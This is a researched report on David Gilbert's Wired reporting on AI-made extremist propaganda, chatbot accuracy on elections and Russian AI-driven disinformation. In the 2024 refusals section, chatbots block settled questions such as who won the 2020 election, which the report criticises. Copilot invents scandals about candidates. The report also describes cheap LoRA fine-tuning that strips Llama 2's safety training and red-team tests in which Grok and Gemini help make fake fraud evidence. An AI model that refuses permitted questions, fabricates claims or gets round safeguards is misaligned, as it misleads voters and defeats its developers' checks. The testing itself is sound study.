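# David Gilbert's Wired reporting on AI, disinformation and elections

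## Gilbert's beat and his first AI stories: extremist propaganda from 2023

David Gilbert covers online extremism and disinformation for Wired, an American technology magazine. Since 2023, some of his reporting has been about chatbots that misinform voters, extremists who experiment with AI image generators, and Russian campaigns that use AI tools to mass-produce propaganda. This account is based on the studies behind his stories, interviews with him, and other people's writing about his articles, not on the articles themselves.

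Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive of the person sharing it, while disinformation is false information spread in order to deceive. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, by the security consultant David Wells (2024), describes two deepfakes that TikTok users shared in November 2023, in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to dismiss the importance of Remembrance Day. Far-right groups amplified them. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. It may use deepfakes, but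 it can also use true stories and fake accounts.

### From Vice to Wired

Gilbert joined Vice in September 2016, after editing jobs at the International Business Times and TrustedReviews. He was still a senior reporter there in April 2023, when he talked about conspiracy theories in Some Dare Call It Conspiracy's podcast episode *Interview • David Gilbert* (2023). Later that year he moved to Wired, which had hired him to cover extremism and disinformation, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. Much of his reporting is about American politics, which he covers from Ireland. The description of his episode of OnePitch's *Coffee with a Journalist* (2025), a podcast about how reporters work, mentions both advantages and challenges of that distance. AI is only part of his beat. *David Gilbert*, a list of his appearances on the New York radio station WNYC, includes discussions of false claims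 about the Israel-Hamas war, conspiracy theories about Boeing and the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024.

Gilbert described some of his method in March 2026, in a radio interview for On the Media's *Hegseth’s Pentagon Axed a Program Meant to Save Civilian Lives*. He said right-wing outlets were covering the war with Iran in a way that favoured the president. But "below the line", in article comments, replies on X and right-wing message boards, he found Trump supporters who were angry about the war and about the handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gilbert has followed this kind of material for about a decade, so he can notice a change of mood early, though not measure it, because commenters are not a fair sample of readers.

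Most of Gilbert's AI stories start with other people's research, including the 2023 story on extremist propaganda and later ones on Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and on Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign that impersonates news outlets. The researchers decide where to look and what to count, and a news story usually includes little of their method. Some of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on the problem or build tools against it. A finding repeated by several outlets reaches more readers, but the repetition isn't further evidence for it.

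### The briefing behind the November 2023 story

On 9 November 2023 Wired published Gilbert's "Here's How Violent Extremists Are Exploiting Generative AI Tools". The research came from Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative with United Nations backing that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material. Its analysts had archived more than 5,000 AI-made items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces, and in a short notice, Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, they set out what they had found:

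- A tech support group sympathetic to Islamic State had published a guide to using ChatGPT without giving oneself away.
- A channel on a popular messaging app was devoted to racist and pro-Nazi images, which its members said they had made with an ordinary app from Google's store.
- An Islamic State supporter claimed to have used an open-source tool to transcribe and translate a message from the group's leadership.
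- A propaganda outlet that supports al-Qaeda had made posters from images that were very probably AI-generated.

Tech Against Terrorism described all this as "tentative experimentation". According to Wells's summary of the full briefing, its analysts saw relatively little evidence that terrorists were exploiting the technology systematically. They expected more to come. The warning that drew attention to Gilbert's story was also about the future. It concerned hash-sharing, the main system the large platforms use to keep known terrorist files off their sites.

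### How hash-sharing works, and how AI could weaken it

Since 2016, platforms have relied on shared hashes to detect extremist content that another company has already identified. When a moderator at one company confirms that an Islamic State video breaks the rules, software computes a hash from the file, a short string of characters that serves as its digital fingerprint. The company adds the hash, without the video, to a database that it shares with other platforms through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. When a user uploads a file to another member's site, the site computes that file's hash and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, it can remove the file or block the upload before anyone sees it, and no second moderator has to watch the video.

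The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Perceptual hashes summarise how a picture looks, so a resized or slightly darkened copy gets a hash close to the original's. The platform treats two pictures as the same if their hashes are within a set distance of each other. A wider distance catches more altered copies, but also more harmless pictures that happen to look similar.

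A generative tool can alter a picture beyond that distance without changing its message, for instance by redrawing the background or the faces. *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, an explainer from Tech Against Terrorism, calls this "media spawning" and describes how an extremist could turn one image or video into thousands of variants that get around hash-matching. It would also work on propaganda that platforms blocked years ago. Each variant that differs enough from the others needs its own database entry, and someone has to find and judge it first. Even with the database working as designed, an entry that used to remove a piece of propaganda everywhere would now remove one version out of thousands, and the extremist could make a thousand more with almost no effort.

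Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, told Gilbert that manipulation at scale "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution", and put the danger about six months away. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the article, went further and presented the Islamic State guide and the al-Qaeda posters as content that had already begun to evade the platforms' defences, but the examples do not show that. A guide to using ChatGPT safely has nothing to do with hashes, and a new poster is missing from the hash database whether or not its maker used AI. Showing that AI had weakened the system would require a file that platforms had already hashed and an AI-altered copy that got past them.

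Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, quoted Hadley's warning from Gilbert's article in a study for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Tech Against Terrorism also refers readers of its explainer to the Wired story. The warning in all three places is therefore one expert's judgement, and that expert's organisation also argues for using generative AI to detect terrorist content. Hadley may well be right about the weak point. The mechanism is sound, and Wells accepted it, but he added that the large platforms have other means, such as language software that finds new posts resembling known terrorist ones.

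### Five thousand items, or five thousand a week?

Accounts of the article disagree about how much AI-made content Tech Against Terrorism found. According to an automated summary on the site Best of AI, the organisation picks up around 5,000 examples each week. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* (2023) gives about 5,000 examples and no weekly rate. The organisation itself wrote that it had archived over 5,000 pieces, a running total.

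A later count makes the weekly figure harder to believe. At the end of May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that used its models. Tech Against Terrorism's response, *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, put the archive at over 20,000 items. In the roughly 29 weeks since Gilbert's story, the archive had grown by about 15,000 items, or a little over 500 a week. At 5,000 a week, it would have grown by some 145,000. Analysts may see far more than they save, but the two figures cannot be reconciled on the public evidence, and the archive total is the one to use.

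Even that total is weak evidence of how fast extremists took up the technology. The count could have quadrupled because they made more, because analysts searched harder, or both, and nobody has compared it with the total propaganda on the same channels. Tech Against Terrorism believed that much more was circulating on messaging apps, but acknowledged in the same statement that experimentation "may well be in its infancy". By then Hadley's six months had passed. The statement described extremists using AI to produce and amplify propaganda, but gave no case of a broken hash.

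### Hitler as a chatbot

On 21 February 2024 Gilbert reported that Gab, a far-right social network, had launched nearly 100 "uncensored" chatbots. One played Osama bin Laden. Another played Adolf Hitler and, according to Wells, openly promoted Holocaust denial. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites the story in its survey of terrorists' use of AI.

The easy way to get an LLM to behave like this is to give it standing instructions, which it receives before every conversation and which tell it what role to play and what to claim. The other way is to change the model itself, which used to be expensive. An LLM multiplies its input by large grids of numbers called weights. A technique called low-rank adaptation leaves a grid W unchanged, trains two much thinner grids, A and B, and adds their product, so that the model runs on W + BA. The training costs little because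 A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W. In October 2023, Wells notes, researchers with a budget of under $200 used the technique to undo the safety training of Llama 2, a Meta model with publicly released weights. The altered model produced hateful content and material on homicide and suicide. Users of the message board 4chan had claimed something similar months earlier, after the first version of Llama leaked.

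People discussing whether such a chatbot could radicalise anyone usually cite the case of a 19-year-old whom British police arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and in the two weeks before he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a virtual companion, some of whose replies seemed to support the plan. The companion was a commercial product, though, with no extremist behind it. In March 2024, Wells thought most terrorist groups lacked the expertise, hardware and time to build a chatbot that could recruit as well as a skilled human. He also saw a practical objection, that a group using a chatbot to recruit cannot be sure who stores the conversations.

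The technical half of that judgement has become outdated faster than the rest, because building a Hitler persona no longer requires a social network. According to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025), the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremists, described custom AIs with names like "Fuhrer AI" in December 2025. MEMRI said their makers had set them up to talk in Hitler's style and promote his genocidal ideology. The discovery doesn't show how many people talk to these bots or what happens to those people afterwards.

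### From experiments to everyday use

When Gilbert wrote his first story, many on the far right were not interested in AI. An October 2023 study of British groups, cited by Wells, found no serious or sustained effort to use it. Their members mostly complained that LLMs were "woke". That changed within about a year. In *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence*, a MEMRI report covering January 2023 to May 2024, Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) described extremists turning to AI to promote their message and spread misinformation. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, concluded that far-right users had successfully exploited AI tools and thereby sped up the spread of harmful content (ICCT, 2024).

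It is harder to establish how common the practice became. For GNET (2025), an academic network on extremism and technology, researchers collected posts from 38 white supremacist channels on the messaging app Telegram, dating from 2018 to April 2024. They searched channels for AI terms and kept only the channels with posts on generative AI, so their sample can be used to study what such channels do with the technology, but not to estimate what share of white supremacist channels use it.

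Neo-Nazi networks have used voice-cloning software to produce Hitler's speeches in English. By September 2024 the videos had drawn over fifty million views on TikTok, X, Instagram and YouTube, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue count reported by GNET. Views don't show how many people were persuaded, and some viewers will have been curious or appalled, but fifty million is well beyond tentative experimentation. The networks didn't need to defeat hash matching, because the recordings were new and no database held their fingerprints. Many also carried no swastika or other overt symbol for a moderator to catch. Ynetnews' *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids* reports that CyberWell, a group that tracks antisemitism online, later saw AI-made songs and gaming clips in the style of Roblox and Minecraft carry antisemitic stories to young audiences, with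 a sharp rise during the conflict with Iran in June 2025.

Terrorist organisations themselves moved more slowly. In September 2025, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) explained why adoption had been relatively slow. Groups had experimented with AI, mainly to make small improvements to what they already did. This fits a prediction in Wells's earlier study that individual supporters would take up AI without direction from organisations. Broekaret and Clarke, who examined Islamic State's record twenty-five years after the September 11 attacks, discuss the limits of the more alarming predictions but still call AI a dangerous tool in jihadist hands.

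Platforms have been adapting too. GIFCT (2025), the forum behind the hash database, gathered 40 researchers, company representatives and officials to review cases of extremist AI use, and wrote a policy brief on building safety into the tools themselves. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports that people who do this defensive work expect AI to cut costs for them as much as for extremists, preserving an "uneasy balance", because they already use AI against most of these threats. This reasoning is weakest for material that breaks no rule. An extremist can use AI to make something merely entertaining, let it spread, and attach a link to a community that hosts the propaganda. The platform has no grounds to remove the first post, so it has no reason to hash it.

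## What chatbots told voters, from December 2023 to the 2026 midterms

A month after his story on extremists, Gilbert reported on false information that nobody had set out to spread. His article of 15 December 2023 looked at how Copilot, the Microsoft chatbot formerly called Bing Chat, answered ordinary questions about elections. Windows Central's *Unverified election claims from Microsoft's AI Chatbot ignite debate* repeats two of Wired's American examples. Asked about candidates, Copilot listed Republicans who had already dropped out. It answered a question about polling stations in the United States with a link to an article about Vladimir Putin's bid for re-election.

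The headline of Gilbert's Wired story, quoted in full in CSET's *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* (2023), ends with "Fake Scandals, and Lies". Researchers from the European organisations AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, whose work the story covered, found that the chatbot invented scandals and also made many ordinary mistakes, such as giving wrong election dates and listing candidates who had retired.

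### How a chatbot that searches the web gets things wrong

Copilot combined GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The software turned a user's question into a search query, Bing ranked the matching pages, and the software extracted passages from them. GPT-4 was given the question and these passages, and generated an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word. The user saw the answer with links to sources. Microsoft had not published a thorough description of how the parts worked together, so outsiders could only infer what caused a particular mistake.

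The search may return an old page, or a passage may reach the LLM without its date. Where the passages leave a gap, the LLM can fill it with whatever was common in its training text. That probably explains why Copilot often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in the German state of Hesse, more than a year after he had left politics. Copilot also reported that a Bavarian party, the Freie Wähler, had lost support after a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet, when it had gained support. Scandals usually lose parties votes, and LLMs tend to generate what is usual. Links to sources did little to protect readers from errors, because Copilot often gave wrong poll numbers while citing a page with the correct ones.

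### The Copilot study

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) covers three elections held in October 2023: the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. The researchers wrote 3,515 questions with advice from political scientists and local journalists. Between 21 August and 2 October, they used automated browsers to question Microsoft's chatbot through Swiss and German internet connections. Microsoft's checks against automated access interrupted this so often that only 867 of the questions got through. The browsers repeated some of these daily, bringing the total to 5,759 conversations. Thirteen coders assessed 1,374 of them.

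The coders first checked each answer for factual errors and classed it as wrong if they found any. They classed an answer without errors as evasive if the chatbot refused, answered a different question, disputed the question or added a disclaimer. They classed the rest as accurate.

| Language of the question | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all answers | Wrong, with evasive answers set aside |
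|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 135 | 72 | 52 | 20% | 28% (52 of 187) |
| German | 221 | 279 | 292 | 37% | 57% (292 of 513) |
| French | 60 | 187 | 76 | 24% | 56% (76 of 136) |
| All | 416 | 538 | 420 | 31% | 50% (420 of 836) |

When Copilot gave a straight answer, it was wrong half the time. The study's usual summary, that a third of the answers were wrong, includes evasive answers in the total, and those can't be wrong. Including them matters most for French, which looks nearly as reliable as English on that measure only because Copilot evaded 58% of the French questions.

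The 50% figure overstates the error rate because it excludes evasive answers, and a correct answer with a disclaimer counted as evasive. If all the evasive answers had been correct, the error rate among answers with real content would have been 31%, so the true figure lies between 31% and 50%. The comparison between languages is also unreliable, because the researchers asked in French only about Switzerland, where Copilot did badly in general. Excluding evasive answers, it was wrong 64% of the time there, against about 40% in Bavaria and in Hesse. A single coder judged most answers, and a second stepped in only when the first could not decide.

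Copilot's answers varied when the researchers repeated a question. Natalie Kerby of AI Forensics told Gilbert that the chatbot was "consistent in its inconsistency". The researchers asked 27 times in German who would become Switzerland's new Federal Councillor, a member of its government. Copilot was right 11 times, was wrong 13 times and evaded the question 3 times. Its answers did not improve as the elections approached and more information became available.

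The invented scandals were rarer but could do more damage to a candidate. In one answer, Copilot accused a Swiss member of parliament running for re-election of taking money from a lobby group financed by drug companies to push for legal cannabis. When the researchers repeated such questions, they never got the same false story twice.

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft early results in October, before the elections. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some answers. It also recommended the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics. Copilot's home page still opened in "Balanced", the setting the researchers had tested and most users probably kept.

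About a month later, the researchers repeated the questions they had shown Microsoft and asked 14 others. Copilot now gave correct poll numbers for Bavaria and an accurate account of the leaflet scandal. In the first round, it had recommended four Telegram channels for news about the Swiss election, three of them extremist or close to it. Now it refused to recommend any, answering a German question in English, which suggests a general block on the subject. But it still invented stories in response to two of three questions about corruption allegations. It also repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about its false answers. The researchers concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. The retest was small, and it better fits the narrower conclusion that Microsoft had fixed several of the answers it knew about, but not Copilot's tendency to make things up.

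### The refusals of 2024

In June 2024 Gilbert reported that neither Microsoft's Copilot nor Google's Gemini would name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. According to The Decoder, they also did not give the results of other elections in the United States and elsewhere. Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide. Microsoft said it would direct some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot for the 2024 election.

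The companies had good reason to be careful. A wrong date or address can keep someone from voting, and the United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026). Early in 2024, election officials and AI researchers tested five LLMs at Columbia University, and Fortune (2024) reported that chatbots were prone to sending voters to polling places that did not exist. That May, journalists at Correctiv, a German investigative outlet, found invented sources in chatbots' answers about elections, according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. In August, Clapman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information* that X's chatbot, Grok, had falsely told users that Kamala Harris could not take over the top of the Democratic ticket. A chatbot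 can avoid such errors by declining to answer and sending the voter to an official page.

The question of who won the 2020 election has a settled answer, and a chatbot can give it without knowing local rules or the day's news. Many Americans believe the false claim that the election was stolen, and someone who has heard it and asks a chatbot may take a refusal as a sign that the matter is open. The argument for refusing is strong only for questions that chatbots often get wrong, but the companies had blocked the whole topic, including questions that chatbots hardly ever get wrong.

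Chatbots did not block election questions consistently, either. A website hosted by San Diego State University records what four chatbots replied on 13 September 2024 when people in two households, one liberal and one conservative, asked whether the 2020 election was stolen from Trump. ChatGPT and Meta AI told both households that it was not. Gemini refused to answer either household. Copilot gave the liberal household a correct answer with sources and refused to answer the conservative one. With one attempt per household, this is not evidence that Copilot treated people differently because of their politics, since a filter that sometimes fails would produce the same result.

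AlgorithmWatch measured that filter on a much larger scale. For the September 2024 elections in the German states of Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg, it collected 598,717 answers to 817 questions from Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models. It reported its findings to the companies after the first two elections, then used the third to check whether anything had changed. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% by the end of the study.

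In *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, AlgorithmWatch credits its research with substantially improving safeguards in German. The timing supports this claim, and the companies that changed nothing provide a rough comparison. Still, Microsoft had announced in June that it would steer election questions away from the chatbot, so some of the change might have happened without the research.

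Blocking more questions also doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more accurate. Copilot blocked questions about how to vote about 80% of the time, but it blocked some kinds of question about parties or candidates only 2% of the time, although false scandals about candidates had been among the worst findings of 2023. Only 5% to 10% of the answers it gave contained clear errors. Gemini refused almost every election question in the browser, but through the interface for software developers, which had no such block, 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first elections and 60% before the last.

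### Fraud myths and fake images in 2026

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June, months before the 2026 midterms, in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten used them to search for information.

Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether six chatbots would endorse common myths about election fraud. All six disputed every myth, even when researchers posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories and kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that he had feared the chatbots would give in, since they tend to agree with insistent users.

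The details were less reliable. A third of responses contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. In one example from Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Anthropic's chatbot Claude rightly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

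Fraud myths may be the easiest falsehoods for a chatbot to reject, because the same ones return at every election and fact-checkers have written about them for years. Planted propaganda is newer, and chatbots have a mixed record on it. They did well in the test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), but the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate nominee.

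The Brennan Center's results were much worse for images. The researchers asked the chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them, and in one session noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. The researchers then tried image, video and audio tools, and every one made at least some convincing fakes, including a forged federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions and a picture of an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Some safeguards were easy to undo. Runway, an image and video generator, produced a picture of someone tampering with ordinary letters instead of ballots, but when the researchers uploaded it to Gemini, Gemini changed the letters to ballots.

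Most of the chatbots could not recognise the fakes afterwards, even those they had made. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required AI companies to put a digital label in the images their tools generate. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in October that most chatbots were not checking for the labels. Norden pointed to a gap in the law, which lets each company use its own kind of label even though another company's detector may be unable to read it.

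The researchers repeated the image tests in October. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT now responded to requests for fake evidence of fraud with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused in April, though some of the text was garbled. The paper's title describes Gemini and Meta AI better than it describes the whole group.

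### The practical questions, three years on

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published the closest American counterpart to the Copilot study in September 2026. Its researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states: 15 practical ones on topics such as registration, identification and mail-in voting, and five leading ones based on local controversies. In June, they put every question to six chatbots in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 prompts.

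*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the English answers to practical questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something useful, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. The remaining 12% were outdated or false and could have seriously misled a voter. In two of them, Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four chatbots scored between 61% and 66%. No chatbot affirmed a false claim more than 4% of the time on the leading questions, in line with the Brennan Center's result.

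The language gap of 2023 had not closed. In Spanish, 55% of the answers to practical questions were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points lower in Spanish than in English, while Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. ISD chose states whose rules were changing or in dispute, so its figures are probably worse than a national average would be. It also asked each question only once, and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have.

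The British think tank Demos tested five services on a single day before the Scottish election of May 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, a companion app. The services answered 34% of the questions incorrectly. According to Local Government Lawyer, the errors included a wrong election date, wrong advice on voter identification, a candidate who did not exist and two invented scandals, one about expenses and one about nepotism. Lepper (2026) reported a Demos poll in which one in five respondents had turned to AI for information about that spring's elections.

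Four studies found chatbot error rates of about a third: 31% for Copilot in 2023, 34% in Scotland, one in three in the Brennan Center's tests, and nearly 36% in a Forum AI study covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). These similar rates don't show that chatbots failed to improve over three years, because the tests did not measure the same thing. All four count answers with at least one error, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one. The errors the Brennan Center found were slips in replies that got the main point right. Copilot's 31% makes it look more reliable than it was, because it evaded so many questions. The 34% in Scotland is Demos's average across services whose reliability varied widely.

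ISD's 12% is the closest 2026 equivalent to the Copilot figure, because ISD, like AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, counted outdated answers as wrong. The two tests used different questions and different chatbots, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress. The difference between products is better established. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) also report large differences between platforms, and between English and Spanish, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covers 151,872 answers on 63 midterm races.

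### Can a chatbot correct a false belief?

The Brennan Center tested how chatbots reply to someone who believes fraud myths, but not whether the replies change that person's mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had tested that in 2024 with people who believed conspiracy theories, and found that conversations with an AI chatbot substantially weakened some of those beliefs and that the effect lasted.

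Researchers from Caltech, Washington University in St. Louis and Cambridge then tested the idea on election rumours, with 5,432 registered voters in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. They used prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). The treatment group received refutations written by GPT-4o, either as an article or in conversation with a chatbot. The control group received AI-written material on neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made false or unproven claims, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. They rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10.

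Prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points. The difference was still 0.20 in the follow-up survey, which 4,385 of the voters answered after the election. Agreement with rumours that a person's refutations had not covered fell by more, 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later, so people seem to have become more sceptical of such claims in general. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points, but after the election the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. By then Republicans, whose candidate had won, had become much more confident whether or not they had received the treatment.

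These effects are small. Before the experiment, Republicans rated the rumours at about 7.0 and Democrats at about 2.5, and prebunking moved people by roughly a fourteenth of that gap. The earlier experiments found larger shifts, but they used open-ended conversations, while this chatbot followed a script and kept to facts about elections. YouGov, the polling company that ran the survey, also supplied participants who had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, people who believe a rumour have to bring it up with the chatbot themselves.

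Talking to the chatbot may not have added much, since people who only read an article became about as sceptical of the rumours. The article group had just 624 people, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the chatbot, but an election office that wants to prebunk a rumour could reasonably start with a web page.

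## Deepfakes and Russian fabrications in the 2024 elections, compared with 2026

The rumours in that experiment, about non-citizens and dead people voting, spread without AI. Before 2024, though, many warnings about AI and elections concerned deepfakes, which some commentators expected to become cheap and convincing enough to change a result. There were 74 national elections that year, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. CIVICUS also cites a 2023 Ipsos survey of more than 21,000 people in 29 countries, three-quarters of whom believed AI made realistic disinformation easier to produce. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. That month, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. In February,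 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord on deceptive election content. The New Republic was already asking whether the attention to AI might be a larger threat than AI itself.

### The false claims about Tim Walz

About two weeks before the American presidential election, Gilbert reported that researchers had linked a smear against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, to a Russian network called Storm-1516. The smear claimed that Walz had abused students when he was a high school teacher. Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024) traces it to an anonymous X user who, in early October, posted supposed screenshots of messages from a victim. Others soon debunked the documents, and the account disappeared. Security Boulevard's *Russian Disinformation Group Behind Bogus Walz Conspiracy* (2024) also describes a video about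 the supposed abuse of a former student. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* counts at least four separate claims, with millions of views in total. One fake video got nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours, according to a Microsoft figure that The New Civil Rights Movement (2024) quotes from the Washington Post.

Gilbert pointed to the network's long history of fake whistleblower videos that push the Kremlin's views. Researchers at Clemson University first identified the operation in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it, according to Facta's *Storm-1516* (2025). One of the researchers, Darren Linvill, told CBS News that at least two of the claims about Walz seemed directly linked to it. A familiar style is a good reason to suspect a network, but someone else could imitate that style.

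On 22 October, an American intelligence official attributed the content about Walz to Russia and mentioned several signs of manipulation, as Klepper (2024) reported in *Russia is behind viral disinformation targeting Walz, intelligence official says*. Such signs can show that a video is fake, but not who made it. On 31 December, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* made more specific accusations. It said that a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, was directed and funded by Russian military intelligence, the GRU. It also said the center had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* notes that officials didn't say which candidate. It was more likely Walz, because the intelligence agencies had already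 blamed Russia for the content about him.

How much AI contributed is less clear. Security Boulevard calls the video a deepfake, while the Treasury wrote only that the center had manipulated a video. The network also didn't always need AI. To spread a false story that Kamala Harris had injured someone in a hit-and-run in 2011, it set up a website for an invented San Francisco news outlet and published a video of the supposed victim. Microsoft identified her as an actor, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*. Posts by right-leaning users about that story got millions of views too.

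### Fake newspapers and fake Americans

Russia's fake news sites relied much more on AI. The security company Recorded Future calls one network of them CopyCop, and suspects that its operators include John Mark Dougan, an American former Marine who fled to Russia. Software copied articles from mainstream outlets, conservative American media and Russian state media, and an LLM rewrote them. Within 24 hours, the network posted the new versions under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. The operators registered 120 new websites in three days in May 2024. The network published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

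The Treasury described the same method and said its purpose was to make apparently separate sites seem to confirm one another's stories. The Moscow center ran its AI tools on its own server so that no foreign hosting company could cut it off, and the GRU helped pay rent on the apartment that housed the server.

After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, these sites circulated a fake recording of Barack Obama. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Pro-Kremlin fake sites spreading false claims ahead of US election, media says*, NewsGuard, which monitors disinformation, found that the audio was AI-generated. Dougan's 171 sites then published AI-rewritten versions of one article about it, all citing the same obscure website.

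Few people on social media shared CopyCop's AI-written articles. In spring 2024 the network began to gain traction with targeted articles written by people, and in June Recorded Future (2024) judged that these were likely to affect elections more than the AI-generated content. A good fake could also spread far beyond the site that first published it. That summer, a French-language site reported that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had bought a Bugatti. It offered a video of a supposed dealership employee and an invoice for €4.5 million as proof, and misspelled the name of the car. Russian state media and a Jordanian outlet repeated the story. MSN, one of the most visited news sites in the world, syndicated the Jordanian article, so its readers would have seen a familiar brand and no trace of the original site. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russian disinformation networks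 ramp up attacks on European elections* (2024), which the Columbia Journalism Review also published, describes how the story spread.

In July 2024 the US Justice Department exposed a bot farm with 968 accounts on X. According to court documents, a deputy editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised it, and its accounts had been spreading pro-Russian stories since 2023. The operators used generative AI to create text and pictures for the profiles, many of which were of Americans who did not exist. Security Management's *Russian Bot Farm Allegedly Used AI to Impersonate Americans Online* explains that inventing believable people used to be one of the slowest parts of running such a farm. The accounts posted videos of Vladimir Putin justifying the war in Ukraine and claims that parts of Poland and Lithuania had been gifts from Russia. The department seized two web domains that the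 operators had used to create email addresses for the accounts, and X suspended the accounts. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people they reached, since a fake account can post for months without a real follower.

### Why the wave of deepfakes did not come

Aspen Digital, which had spent the year helping people prepare for AI's effects on elections, concluded afterwards that the worst cases had not happened at scale. Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce, but voters still have to see it, believe it and change their vote because of it. They already encounter more political material than they can take in, and those who want false stories already have plenty.

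Changing votes is the hardest part. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that if well-funded professional campaigns achieve so little, anonymous fakes are unlikely to do better.

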